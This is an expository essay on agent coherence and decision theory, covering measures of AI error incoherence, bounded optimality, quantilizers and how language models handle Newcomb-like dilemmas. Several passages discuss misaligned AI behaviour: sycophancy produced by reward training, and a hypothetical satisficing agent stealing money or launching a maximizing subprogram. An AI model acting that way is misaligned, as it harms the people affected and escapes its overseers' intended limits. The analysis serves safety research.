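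The preference for inaction could be a moral view, since some philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The tendency to answer "no" is harder to defend, because it makes the answer depend on how someone phrases the question. It also fits poorly with the idea that AI systems simply inherit human errors, since people didn't show it.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* attributes the human biases found in these models partly to training data that people produced, and raters can add more. Research on human bias is therefore a useful guide to which errors to look for in language models, but it is less useful for a future system that learns mainly from the results of its own actions.

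Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measured how far models fall short of the best answers by the standard they were trained to meet. On one set of conversations, where another model judged the answers, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell short by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 72-billion-parameter version by 0.12. Further training toward the standard reduced such gaps but didn't close them. However, the "rational" score came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and on math problems it was a perfect score. A model that can't solve a problem therefore counts as irrational, so the results reflect ability more than coherence.

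### Consistent and scattered errors

If advanced AI systems do something their designers didn't intend, they might be pursuing a wrong goal consistently, or they might be acting in ways that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used bias and variance to measure the difference. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a consistent part and a scattered part. They define error-incoherence as the scattered part's share of the total:

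error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A model whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has 1 for each. The larger model makes a fifth as much error and is more consistent in absolute terms, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small one.

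Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was scattered. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were still much more incoherent, though about as accurate as shorter ones.

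The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

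When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias didn't change. Averaging works for exam questions, but an AI system that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and average over other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited in two ways. A model can make the same mistake repeatedly without having a wrong goal, for example because it has a false belief about chemistry. The tasks also had clear right answers, which the researchers believe the training had rewarded properly. They acknowledge that if developers train a capable system toward a badly specified goal, bias could dominate its errors. Sycophancy is a mild example, because training on raters' approval can push a model toward the same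 fault in almost every answer.

Their measure also differs from the coherence that the axioms require. A model could give scattered answers to hard science questions and still have transitive preferences, or it could make the Allais choices every time, with no scatter. This is why Hägele and colleagues can find large models incoherent when carrying out a long task, while Mazeika and colleagues find them increasingly coherent when ranking outcomes in a single answer. A system could rank outcomes like a utility maximizer and still be unreliable at bringing about the ones it ranks highest.

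### What human inconsistency adds

In a survey reported in *The Hot Mess of AI*, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and a second group ranked them by how coherent their behavior is. The more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. But these rankings are impressions, and because an intelligent agent does more kinds of things, observers may find it harder to see the purpose they share.

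People who make the Allais choices show that a capable agent can violate the axioms, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence requires coherence. Testing whether coherence rises or falls with capability requires comparing agents of different capability, and there is little human evidence of that kind. Graduate students with statistical training made fewer errors on the Linda problem than undergraduates did, but they had studied the rule that the problem tests.

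Comparing humans with other species again raises the problem of determining what an agent wants. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about her own payoff should accept any offer above zero. Pothos and Pleskac report that chimpanzees sometimes play this way, while people sometimes give weight to fairness. Chimpanzees are closer to maximizing utility only if utility depends solely on the player's own payoff. A person who turns down an insulting offer may be maximizing a utility function that includes fairness.

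If people were perfectly consistent, skeptics would lack their clearest example of an intelligent agent that breaks the axioms. The money pumps, Shah's twitching robot and Thornley's policy would be unaffected, because none of them uses data about people. Researchers would also still have to test language models to find out how coherent they are.

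## Decision procedures for agents with limited computation

The axioms of expected utility specify when an agent's preferences are consistent, but not how the agent can find its best option. Comparing every option usually takes more time than the agent has. In Simon's satisficing, the agent sets an aspiration level (the least it will accept), examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

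Suppose a renter is looking for an apartment. Each one is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with every value equally likely, and she loses 2 on that scale with each viewing. If she has an offer worth t, one more viewing will improve on it by (100 − t)²/200 on average. This equals 2 at t = 80, so she should take the first apartment worth 80 or more. If she lost 8 with each viewing, she should take the first one worth 60 or more.

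Given the cost of viewings, stopping at 80 is the best policy anyone could follow, so being smarter wouldn't help the renter. By contrast, Simon wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Engineers use a rule similar to the renter's when they care about several things and can't combine them into one score. For example, they might make a classifier as accurate as possible while keeping its false alarms and running time below set limits.

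### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing leaves the designer only one thing to adjust, the aspiration level. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) wanted a standard that covers the whole design. They first argue that no machine can be perfectly rational in a complicated environment, because it would always have to take the action with the highest expected utility without delay, and calculation takes time. They also criticize the standard AI researchers had often settled for, which requires only that a program eventually find what would have been the best action at the start. A chess program that meets this standard picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

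Russell and Subramanian's own standard is bounded optimality. For a given machine and environment, the bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best in that environment among all the programs the machine can run. They assume that a machine can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be best, and the machine can always meet the standard by running it.

They illustrate the idea with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that one program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds per letter, while another reads 95% correctly in one second. If a letter arrives every second and the machine must reject any it can't process in time, the accurate program sorts only 33% of the mail correctly and the fast one sorts 95%. If a letter arrives every three seconds, the accurate program is better. At the faster rate, the fast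 program still misreads some letters that the other could have read, but calling those errors irrational would ignore the time limit.

### The value of a computation

A program can also decide as it runs whether to keep computing. AI researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Its basic quantity is the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's choice from doing the computation, minus a penalty for the time and other resources it uses.

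Suppose that option A is worth 10 and option B is worth either 4 or 12, with equal probability. B is worth 8 on average, so without further thought the agent picks A and gets 10. If it first finds out what B is worth, it gets 12 half the time and 10 the other half, or 11 on average. Finding out therefore gains 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the computation required lowers the agent's payoff by less than 1.

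The agent gains from finding out B's value only when the answer changes its choice. If B were worth either 1 or 9, the agent would be just as uncertain about B, but finding out would be useless because it would pick A either way.

Two computations can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose B is worth 7 plus two possible bonuses of 2, each with an even chance, so it is worth 9 on average. Checking one bonus can raise that average to 10 at best, which only ties with A, so the check gains nothing. Checking both has a one-in-four chance of showing that B is worth 11, which is 1 more than A, so it gains 0.25 on average. A program that evaluates one check at a time would therefore make neither.

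Planning several computations ahead avoids this mistake, but the planning also takes time. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids the regress of planning how to plan by comparing whole programs in advance. A chess program that always looks six moves ahead may waste computation in some positions and still be the best program for its machine.

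### Anchoring as a way to save time

These ideas came from AI, and psychologists later applied them to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) treat the mind as the machine and ask what program would be best for it. A researcher using this method specifies a mental process's purpose and limits, derives the strategy that best serves that purpose within those limits, and compares it with what people do.

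Anchoring is the best-known example. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a wheel of fortune produced a random number. People judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Their median estimate was higher when the wheel had given a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon.

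Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask whether it could be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate while it is still biased toward its starting point, or anchor. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value seems more probable than the old one. *Pause before action* later applied this model to another task. An earlier paper, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012), found that such a process can give a reasonably accurate answer long before the starting point stops influencing it. Because each step takes time, it may therefore be best to stop while the answer is still biased toward the anchor.

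A simplified version without the randomness shows why. Suppose the anchor is 40 points too high, each step halves the remaining error, and every point of error costs the person $1. The first four steps save her $20, $10, $5 and $2.50. If each step takes time worth $3, she should stop after three steps, with an estimate 5 points too high. If each step takes time worth $6, she should stop after two, 10 points too high. If errors cost twice as much and each step still takes time worth $3, she should take a fourth step and end up 2.5 points too high.

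Lieder and colleagues report that their model explains ten findings about anchoring. Several concern limited mental resources, such as the finding that time pressure, distraction and alcohol all reduce adjustment away from the anchor. The model explains less well why people start from the anchor. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a number is above 65 probably has a reason for mentioning 65, so it is a sensible place to start. This doesn't explain why people start from a number picked by a wheel of fortune, unless they are misapplying a habit from conversation.

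One could object that this kind of explanation can fit almost any error, because the researcher chooses the goal, the available steps and the penalty for each step. In the simplified example, any penalty between 5 and 10 per step explains estimates that are 10 points off, and any penalty between 10 and 20 explains estimates that are 20 points off. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer faced the same problem, with two unknowns and only one known quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that when people's behavior doesn't match a rational analysis, researchers have traditionally changed the goal or the environment in the model, brought in more psychological detail, or added computational limits. Any of these changes may be correct, but a theory that can be adjusted to fit every mismatch predicts very little.

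The best reply is to change the penalties for time and errors and predict how people will respond. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) did this in two further experiments. People adjusted less from the anchor when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether the anchor was their own or supplied by the experimenter. The prediction could have failed, because in most earlier experiments paying people to be accurate had not reduced their bias toward anchors that the experimenter supplied.

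Still, the experiments show only that people respond to costs, not that they stop adjusting at the best point. Someone who always made half the ideal adjustment would respond in the same directions. And *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that the grogginess people feel on waking at night did not increase the bias, although one might expect a groggy person to adjust less. A defender of the theory could answer that grogginess doesn't make this kind of thinking harder, but would need separate evidence for that. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, and their method is easier to defend as a source of hypotheses than as a judgment of how rational people are.

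The objection hardly affects AI designers, because they know the machine, choose the goal, and can measure the resources a computation uses. They also don't need the anchoring experiments, since AI researchers were already using the principle that explains anchoring. Programs for sorting mail would be the same even if experiments had shown that people ignore how long they spend thinking.

### When simple rules predict better

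Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones even when time and computation are unlimited, because simple rules have less variance. The discussion so far has assumed instead that simple methods give up some accuracy to save time. If Gigerenzer and Brighton are right, AI designers might learn something from human shortcuts.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how simple a useful rule can be. He predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they had sex. Of 30 happily married couples, only two fought more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did, so the rule was right about 40 of the 42. Dawes claimed only that such rules are efficient and often predict almost as well as a formula with fitted weights. Gigerenzer's group later found that on small samples these rules could beat the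 fitted formula, as take-the-best does.

An example with one clue shows why. Suppose the ideal weight for the clue is 1.2. A simple rule that always uses a weight of 1 has a squared bias of 0.04 and no variance, so its average squared error is 0.04. Suppose a statistical method estimates the weight from n past cases with no bias and a variance of 1/n. With 10 cases, its average squared error is 0.1, so the simple rule is better. With 25 cases, the two are equal. With 100 cases, the statistical method is better because its error has fallen to 0.01.

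This argument applies to machines as much as to people, but it favors simple rules only where data are scarce. Someone also has to know which rule to use, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some simple rule does well on almost every standard data set, but no single rule does well on all of them. Statisticians can also reduce variance without a simple rule, by fitting all the weights and penalizing extreme ones. Gigerenzer's work is a good reason not to assume that more complicated methods are more accurate, but a weaker reason to build human heuristics into a system that has learned from millions of examples.

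Some human limits may help people learn. When two things are strongly correlated, samples of five to nine cases are especially likely to exaggerate the correlation, which makes it easier to notice. Adult short-term memory holds about seven items, so its size may be an adaptation for detecting correlations. But small samples also lead people to notice more correlations that don't exist. A machine with a larger memory would not need this limit, because it could always choose to look at only seven cases.

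### How long to think and when to ask

The value of a computation now matters in practice for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and each minute of reasoning costs 3 cents. If the first minute raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the second to 84% and the third to 85%, they are worth 10, 4 and 1 cents. The model should stop after two minutes because the third is worth less than it costs.

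In practice, someone has to estimate those gains before the model reasons, and for the specific question rather than an average one. The length of the reasoning is a poor guide. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, longer reasoning was about as accurate as shorter reasoning, and its errors were more scattered.

AI agents that work for hours or days raise the same issue on a larger scale. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource use among these agents' recurring failures. Operating systems can already limit a program's time and memory, but those limits don't depend on the program's purpose. For an ordinary program, Foster writes, termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". He argues that agents need budgets tied to the value of their goals, and that developers should also treat human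 supervisors' attention as a scarce resource.

Asking a person for help is a computation that mainly uses that person's attention. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its user wants it to delete a folder. Deleting the folder is worth 1 if the agent is right and −100 if it is wrong, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so an agent that doesn't ask should leave the folder alone. Asking first is worth 0.95 minus the burden of the interruption, so the agent should ask if that burden is less than 0.95. If a wrong deletion were worth only −1, deleting without asking would be worth 0.90, and the agent should ask only if the burden were less than 0.05.

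The calculation goes wrong if the agent is overconfident. Even with a penalty of 100 for a mistake, an agent that is 99.9% confident would give immediate deletion an expected value of about 0.9, and would ask only if the penalty for interrupting were less than 0.1. If it is really right 95% of the time, each deletion loses 4.05 on average. Checking the agent's confidence against its actual record would help more here than any refinement of the stopping rule.

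Research on people helps predict what the user will do when the agent asks. A busy person may approve a request without reading it, which makes the answer worth less than the formula assumes. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, note that recent AI safety proposals have taken up resource rationality because the people whom AI systems serve have limited cognitive abilities. Psychologists borrowed this idea from AI, and AI researchers now use it to describe users.

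### Whether limited optimization makes a goal safer

An agent that satisfices, aiming only for "good enough", isn't necessarily safer, even though training that pushed harder toward an imperfect reward produced more sycophancy. Suppose someone asks an agent to raise at least $10,000 for a charity. A bake sale might reach that sum, and so might stealing $1 million. The aspiration level, here $10,000, excludes only plans that raise too little, so the agent's choice between these two depends on which it considers first.

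A stricter threshold can make things worse. If the agent must be 99.9% sure of raising the money, a bake sale may not qualify, and perhaps only extreme plans will. The agent might also write and run a second program that raises as much money as possible, since that would probably reach $10,000. Simon proposed satisficing to save effort, so there was never much reason to expect it to prevent harm.

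Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a method that does come with a guarantee. Her "quantilizer" starts with a distribution of plans that the designer trusts, such as the plans people would make for the same task. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

With q = 0.1, each plan in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and all the others drop to zero. No plan's probability can rise by a factor of more than 1/q. Therefore, for any kind of harm that is never less than zero:

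expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even for harms the designer didn't anticipate, because the proof uses only the probabilities.

Suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one that scores highest is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Picking a plan at random gives an expected harm of 1, while an agent that maximizes always picks the disaster and does 1,000 units of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the disaster one time in 100, for an expected harm of 10.

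Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, has a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N that the model writes, so selection raises its probability by a factor of at most N. This bound can be useful when a fault is rare, because a multiple of a small risk may still be acceptable, but it offers no protection against a fault that is already common. In the earlier example, 30% of the original answers agreed with the user's false belief. Eight times 30% is more than 100%, so the bound would hold even if every selected answer agreed with that belief.

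The guarantee also weakens if the agent applies the method to each step instead of to a whole plan. If it quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1, the guarantee only limits the increase in harm to a factor of 10^10, or 10 billion. And the agent can't produce a plan outside the trusted distribution, so a designer who wants better plans than people could devise has to trust a source other than people's plans. The mathematics doesn't depend on psychology, but if the designer does trust people's plans, the result's safety depends on how often those plans do harm, which researchers can find out only by studying people.

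### Reasoning as the user does

A quantilizer built on people's plans stays close to what people would do. Some researchers also want AI systems to stay close to how people think. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many people prefer to delegate to a machine that reasons as they would with enough time and information and that explains its reasoning truthfully, particularly when the stakes are high. In such cases, they add, some people may trust only this kind of machine to act for them.

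In one study, 150 Americans compared three hypothetical AI systems of equal accuracy: one that couldn't explain its decisions, one that explained a process foreign to human thinking, and one that explained a human-like process. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants were least likely to have any preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. When asked about self-driving cars or kidney transplants, more than a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide much as they themselves would with enough time and information.

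The descriptions may have influenced participants' answers. Keswani and colleagues told them that the human-like system was designed to mirror a "thoughtful, informed person", while the other system's reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign", and few people would choose a system described the second way. The survey also gave all three options the same accuracy, so it can't show how many lives people would give up for familiar reasoning. Keswani and colleagues reply that human-like reasoning need not be less accurate, and that early attempts at it have not always reduced accuracy.

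The better evidence is that existing methods misdescribe how people decide. Researchers often model a person's choices with a weighted sum, in which every factor counts a little. But in interviews about such decisions, many people described rules with thresholds, much like Simon's aspiration levels. A physician might refuse to consider any patient below some chance of survival, whatever else is true of that patient. A weighted sum could match most of her past decisions and still choose a patient below her limit in a new case, because other factors outweighed it. Here, knowing which heuristics people use changes what a designer should build.

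The opposing argument is that a machine that copies people's judgments will also copy the mistakes their limits cause. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral reasoning by its breadth, which is how many affected parties and relationships a person keeps track of, and its depth, which is how many steps ahead she follows the consequences. Both take effort, so increasing one leaves less effort for the other. Suppose a policy does 10 units of good this year and 4 units of harm in each of the next three years. Someone who looks two years ahead sees a net benefit of 2 and approves, but the full total is −2. A machine trained on that person's judgments would learn to approve too, even if it could easily have included the third year's harm. Kanwal and colleagues therefore want machines whose moral reasoning expands as their resources grow.

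Their framework is a mathematical model with no experiments. It also measures every judgment against a fixed moral objective without specifying what that objective is. This makes it hard to tell whether a judgment reflects a person's limited capacity or their values. A parent who cares more about her own child than about strangers may lack the capacity to consider everyone, or she may think that parents should put their children first. A machine that expanded her concern would correct a mistake in the first case but overrule her values in the second.

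The two positions are closer than they appear. Keswani and colleagues want a machine to copy how people would reason with enough time and information, and more than half of their participants thought it very desirable or essential to be able to correct a system's errors and biases. A designer could try to keep the considerations that a person thinks should matter and drop the shortcuts she takes because she is busy. To tell them apart, the designer could show the physician cases in which her threshold and a fuller calculation give different answers, give her time to think, and ask which answer she stands by. Keswani and colleagues suggest something similar for people whose choices conflict with their stated principles, but acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how best to do it.

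## Newcomb's problem and the choice of a decision theory

An agent with unlimited computation would still need to know which quantity to compute. Expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, but philosophers disagree about which probability to use when a choice is evidence of something it can't affect. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

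You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. You know all of this, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

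*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick saw two seemingly valid arguments. The first is that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million and people who take both usually leave with $1,000, so you should take one. The second is that the money is already in place, and taking both boxes gets you whatever is in the opaque box plus $1,000, so you should take both.

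Evidential decision theory recommends one box. It uses the probability of each outcome given that you make a particular choice. If the predictor is right with probability p, and we treat value as just money, the expected values are:

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is worth more on average whenever p, the predictor's accuracy, is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

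Causal decision theory counts only what your choice would bring about. Let q be the probability that the million is already in the box. Your choice can't change q, so the expected values are:

one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is and however good the predictor's record. A causal theorist can still agree that one-boxers end up richer. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes how the philosopher James Joyce accepts this and still defends taking both boxes. He grants that learning you had taken one box would be good news, because you would almost certainly be rich, but he thinks you should choose an act for its effects, not for what it reveals about you.

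### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A good predictor has to work out what that function will output. If the output is "one box", the predictor's calculation gave the same output yesterday, and the million is there. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

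It differs from evidential theory in a case called the smoking lesion. Suppose that a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so a simple version of evidential theory advises against it, although abstaining can't remove the lesion. Functional theory permits smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function. (Defenders of evidential theory reply that once a person has noticed her craving, actually smoking tells her nothing more.)

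In another case, Parfit's hitchhiker, functional theory disagrees with both causal and evidential theory. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, paying would neither bring him any benefit nor be evidence of one, so he would refuse under causal or evidential theory. The driver would foresee this and leave him in the desert. Under functional theory he would pay, so she would give him the ride.

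The main objection is that functional decision theory can require an agent to accept a loss it can see. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor adds the million only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 whether or not you saw the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who always leaves the $1,000 can expect $990,000, while someone who leaves it only when the million is there can expect $10,990. The reasoning that led the hitchhiker to pay therefore favors always leaving it. But the predictor is wrong one time in 100, and a person who follows this policy then sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 anyway, and gets nothing.

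A defender will say that people who would take the $1,000 rarely see a million. The critic can accept this and answer that becoming a certain kind of person may be wise even if some of that person's acts are foolish. The dispute is partly about whether a decision theory should evaluate single acts or whole policies.

An AI designer chooses a policy. If she writes the program before the predictor examines it, her choice affects the prediction, so even under causal decision theory she should build a program that takes one box. This removes some of the disagreement, but only for predictions made after the program is written. A program that keeps revising its own decision procedure will still have to choose between decision theories.

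### Programs that can be copied or read

For people, such reliable predictions are mostly hypothetical. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book on the subject, Spencer calls the two boxes fantastical but suggests that realistic versions of the problem might arise in monetary policy, some elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Programs are easier to predict, because someone with a copy of an AI agent can run it in a simulated situation to see what it does. A program can also meet copies of itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem in research on learning agents, and claims that causal and evidential theories both fail to capture the problem's causal structure.

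In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns $1 more whatever the other player does, so causal theory recommends it. But suppose the players make the same choice with probability p. A player can then expect 3p dollars given that she cooperates, and p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 − 3p, given that she defects. Evidential theory therefore recommends cooperating when p is above two thirds. Two exact copies that follow evidential theory get $3 each, while two that follow causal theory get $1 each.

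These theories are easier to apply to exact copies than to agents that are only similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that many AI agents use the same language model, and that models from different companies often make similar errors and strategic decisions. Two agents might know only that they gave the same answers 95% of the time in tests. An agent using evidential decision theory can treat that figure as evidence of what the other will do, but one using functional decision theory needs to know whether both agents are computing the same function, which the figure doesn't settle.

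### What people choose

Researchers have put Newcomb's problem to several groups, with very different results.

| Group | Number of people | Share choosing one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, experiment 1 | 99 | 85% |
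| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, experiment 2 | 92 | 34% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% |

The magazine's readers had just read an argument for each side and chose to write in, so they were not a random sample. The 1979 participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to prevent this belief by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that used a database of earlier choices, and a majority still took one box.

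Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from 2020, 39% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% toward one, and 31% gave some other answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Decision theorists were less divided. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 22 in the group favored two boxes and 23% favored one.

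The experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* used a game show in place of the boxes. The host offers $1,000, and a machine with 2 million correct predictions and no errors has already sent $1 million to the bank account of anyone it predicted would refuse. Participants in the first experiment weren't told how the machine made its predictions. Those in the second read that it used information collected before the show. They were also asked to work out what they would earn if the machine were wrong, whereas the first group was asked only about correct predictions.

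The share of participants who refused the $1,000 fell from 85% to 34%. The researchers think the extra questions probably mattered most, because they drew attention to the fact that the choice doesn't affect whether the million is there. This is plausible, but the experiments also recruited participants from different websites, and each excluded more than two thirds of them for failing to follow instructions or answer comprehension questions correctly. An experiment that changed one thing at a time could show which change mattered.

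The participants who took the $1,000 don't seem to have reasoned as Joyce does. The researchers asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and asked which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 wanted to learn that they had taken the $1,000, although this would mean they almost certainly hadn't received the million.

### Quasi-magical thinking

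Shafir and Tversky also studied the prisoner's dilemma. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992), they report that many people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This breaks Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an option on learning that something happened, and also on learning that it didn't, you should prefer it before you find out.

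*The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) suggests that people can have a different reason for the same choice under each possible outcome, but no clear reason while the outcome is unknown. For example, a student might book a vacation to celebrate passing an exam or to console herself for failing it, but put off booking until she knows her result. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma could defect to take advantage of a cooperator or to protect herself from a defector, but neither reason clearly applies if she doesn't know which she faces.

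This explains why people may fail to choose defection, but not why they would find cooperation attractive. To explain the attraction, Shafir and Tversky proposed quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player or the predictor, though they would deny believing it. In their view, if backward causation is ruled out, people have no reason to take only one box.

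That last step assumes causal theory. An evidential theorist would expect the same pattern from a sensible person who thinks that others reason as she does. Her own choice is evidence about the other player's move only until she learns that move, and after that defecting earns an extra dollar. With the payoffs above, someone who thinks that the other player will match her choice 80% of the time expects $2.40 from cooperating and $1.60 from defecting, but should defect once she learns the other player's move. The sure-thing principle is only safe to use when a choice carries no information about the uncertain event, and evidential and causal theorists disagree about whether that information should matter.

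People may also be following causal decision theory while holding an unusual belief about causes. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that when two things are very strongly correlated, people tacitly treat one as causing the other. In Newcomb's problem, even a slight suspicion of this kind is enough to justify leaving the $1,000. If you think there is a 0.2% chance that leaving it will put the million in the box, leaving it adds $2,000 to your expected winnings and costs you $1,000. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has made a similar argument.

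So people could choose one box because of quasi-magical thinking, sensible use of a correlation, or a mistaken belief about causes. The drop from 85% to 34% best fits a mistaken belief about causes, because the correlation was equally strong in both experiments. However, the other differences between the experiments weaken that evidence. A better test would keep the causal story fixed, vary how reliable the predictor is or how similar the other player is, and ask participants what they think their choice affects.

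The number of people who favor each choice can't settle which theory is right, just as answers to the Linda problem can't refute the conjunction rule. But the conjunction rule has a proof, while decision theorists often argue from intuitions about cases, and experiments can show that an intuition is weaker evidence than it seemed. If people take one box because they vaguely suppose that doing so puts the money there, their choice doesn't support evidential theory, because causal theory would also recommend one box if they were right. Similarly, an explanation of why other people favor two boxes could weaken the case for causal theory.

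### What language models choose

Researchers who test language models on Newcomb-like problems separate questions about capability from questions about attitude. A capability question has an answer that everyone accepts, such as which option causal theory recommends in a given case. An attitude question is about what the agent should do when the theories disagree. Kundu and colleagues credit earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues with finding that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favorable to evidential theory. They also report that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

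This trend is no stronger evidence for evidential decision theory than a majority of people favoring it would be. The specialists in the PhilPapers survey, who presumably also understand the arguments well, mostly favor taking both boxes. A model's attitude might come from the reasoning in its training text, from later training, or from how a question is phrased.

Some questions measure more than which decision theory a model favors. Emery Cooper gives an example in comments on a post about the Opus 4.7 system card. An AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to follow causal rather than evidential theory, and the model must say whether the assistant is required to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but someone who favors evidential theory could easily think that no warning is required. Cooper set aside 16 such questions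 and found 17 others on which the model didn't fully agree with evidential theory. Functional theory gives the same answer as evidential theory on 13 of those 17, so a preference for functional theory can't explain most of the departures.

To test what models do when correlation matters, Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was, with ten trials per setting. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

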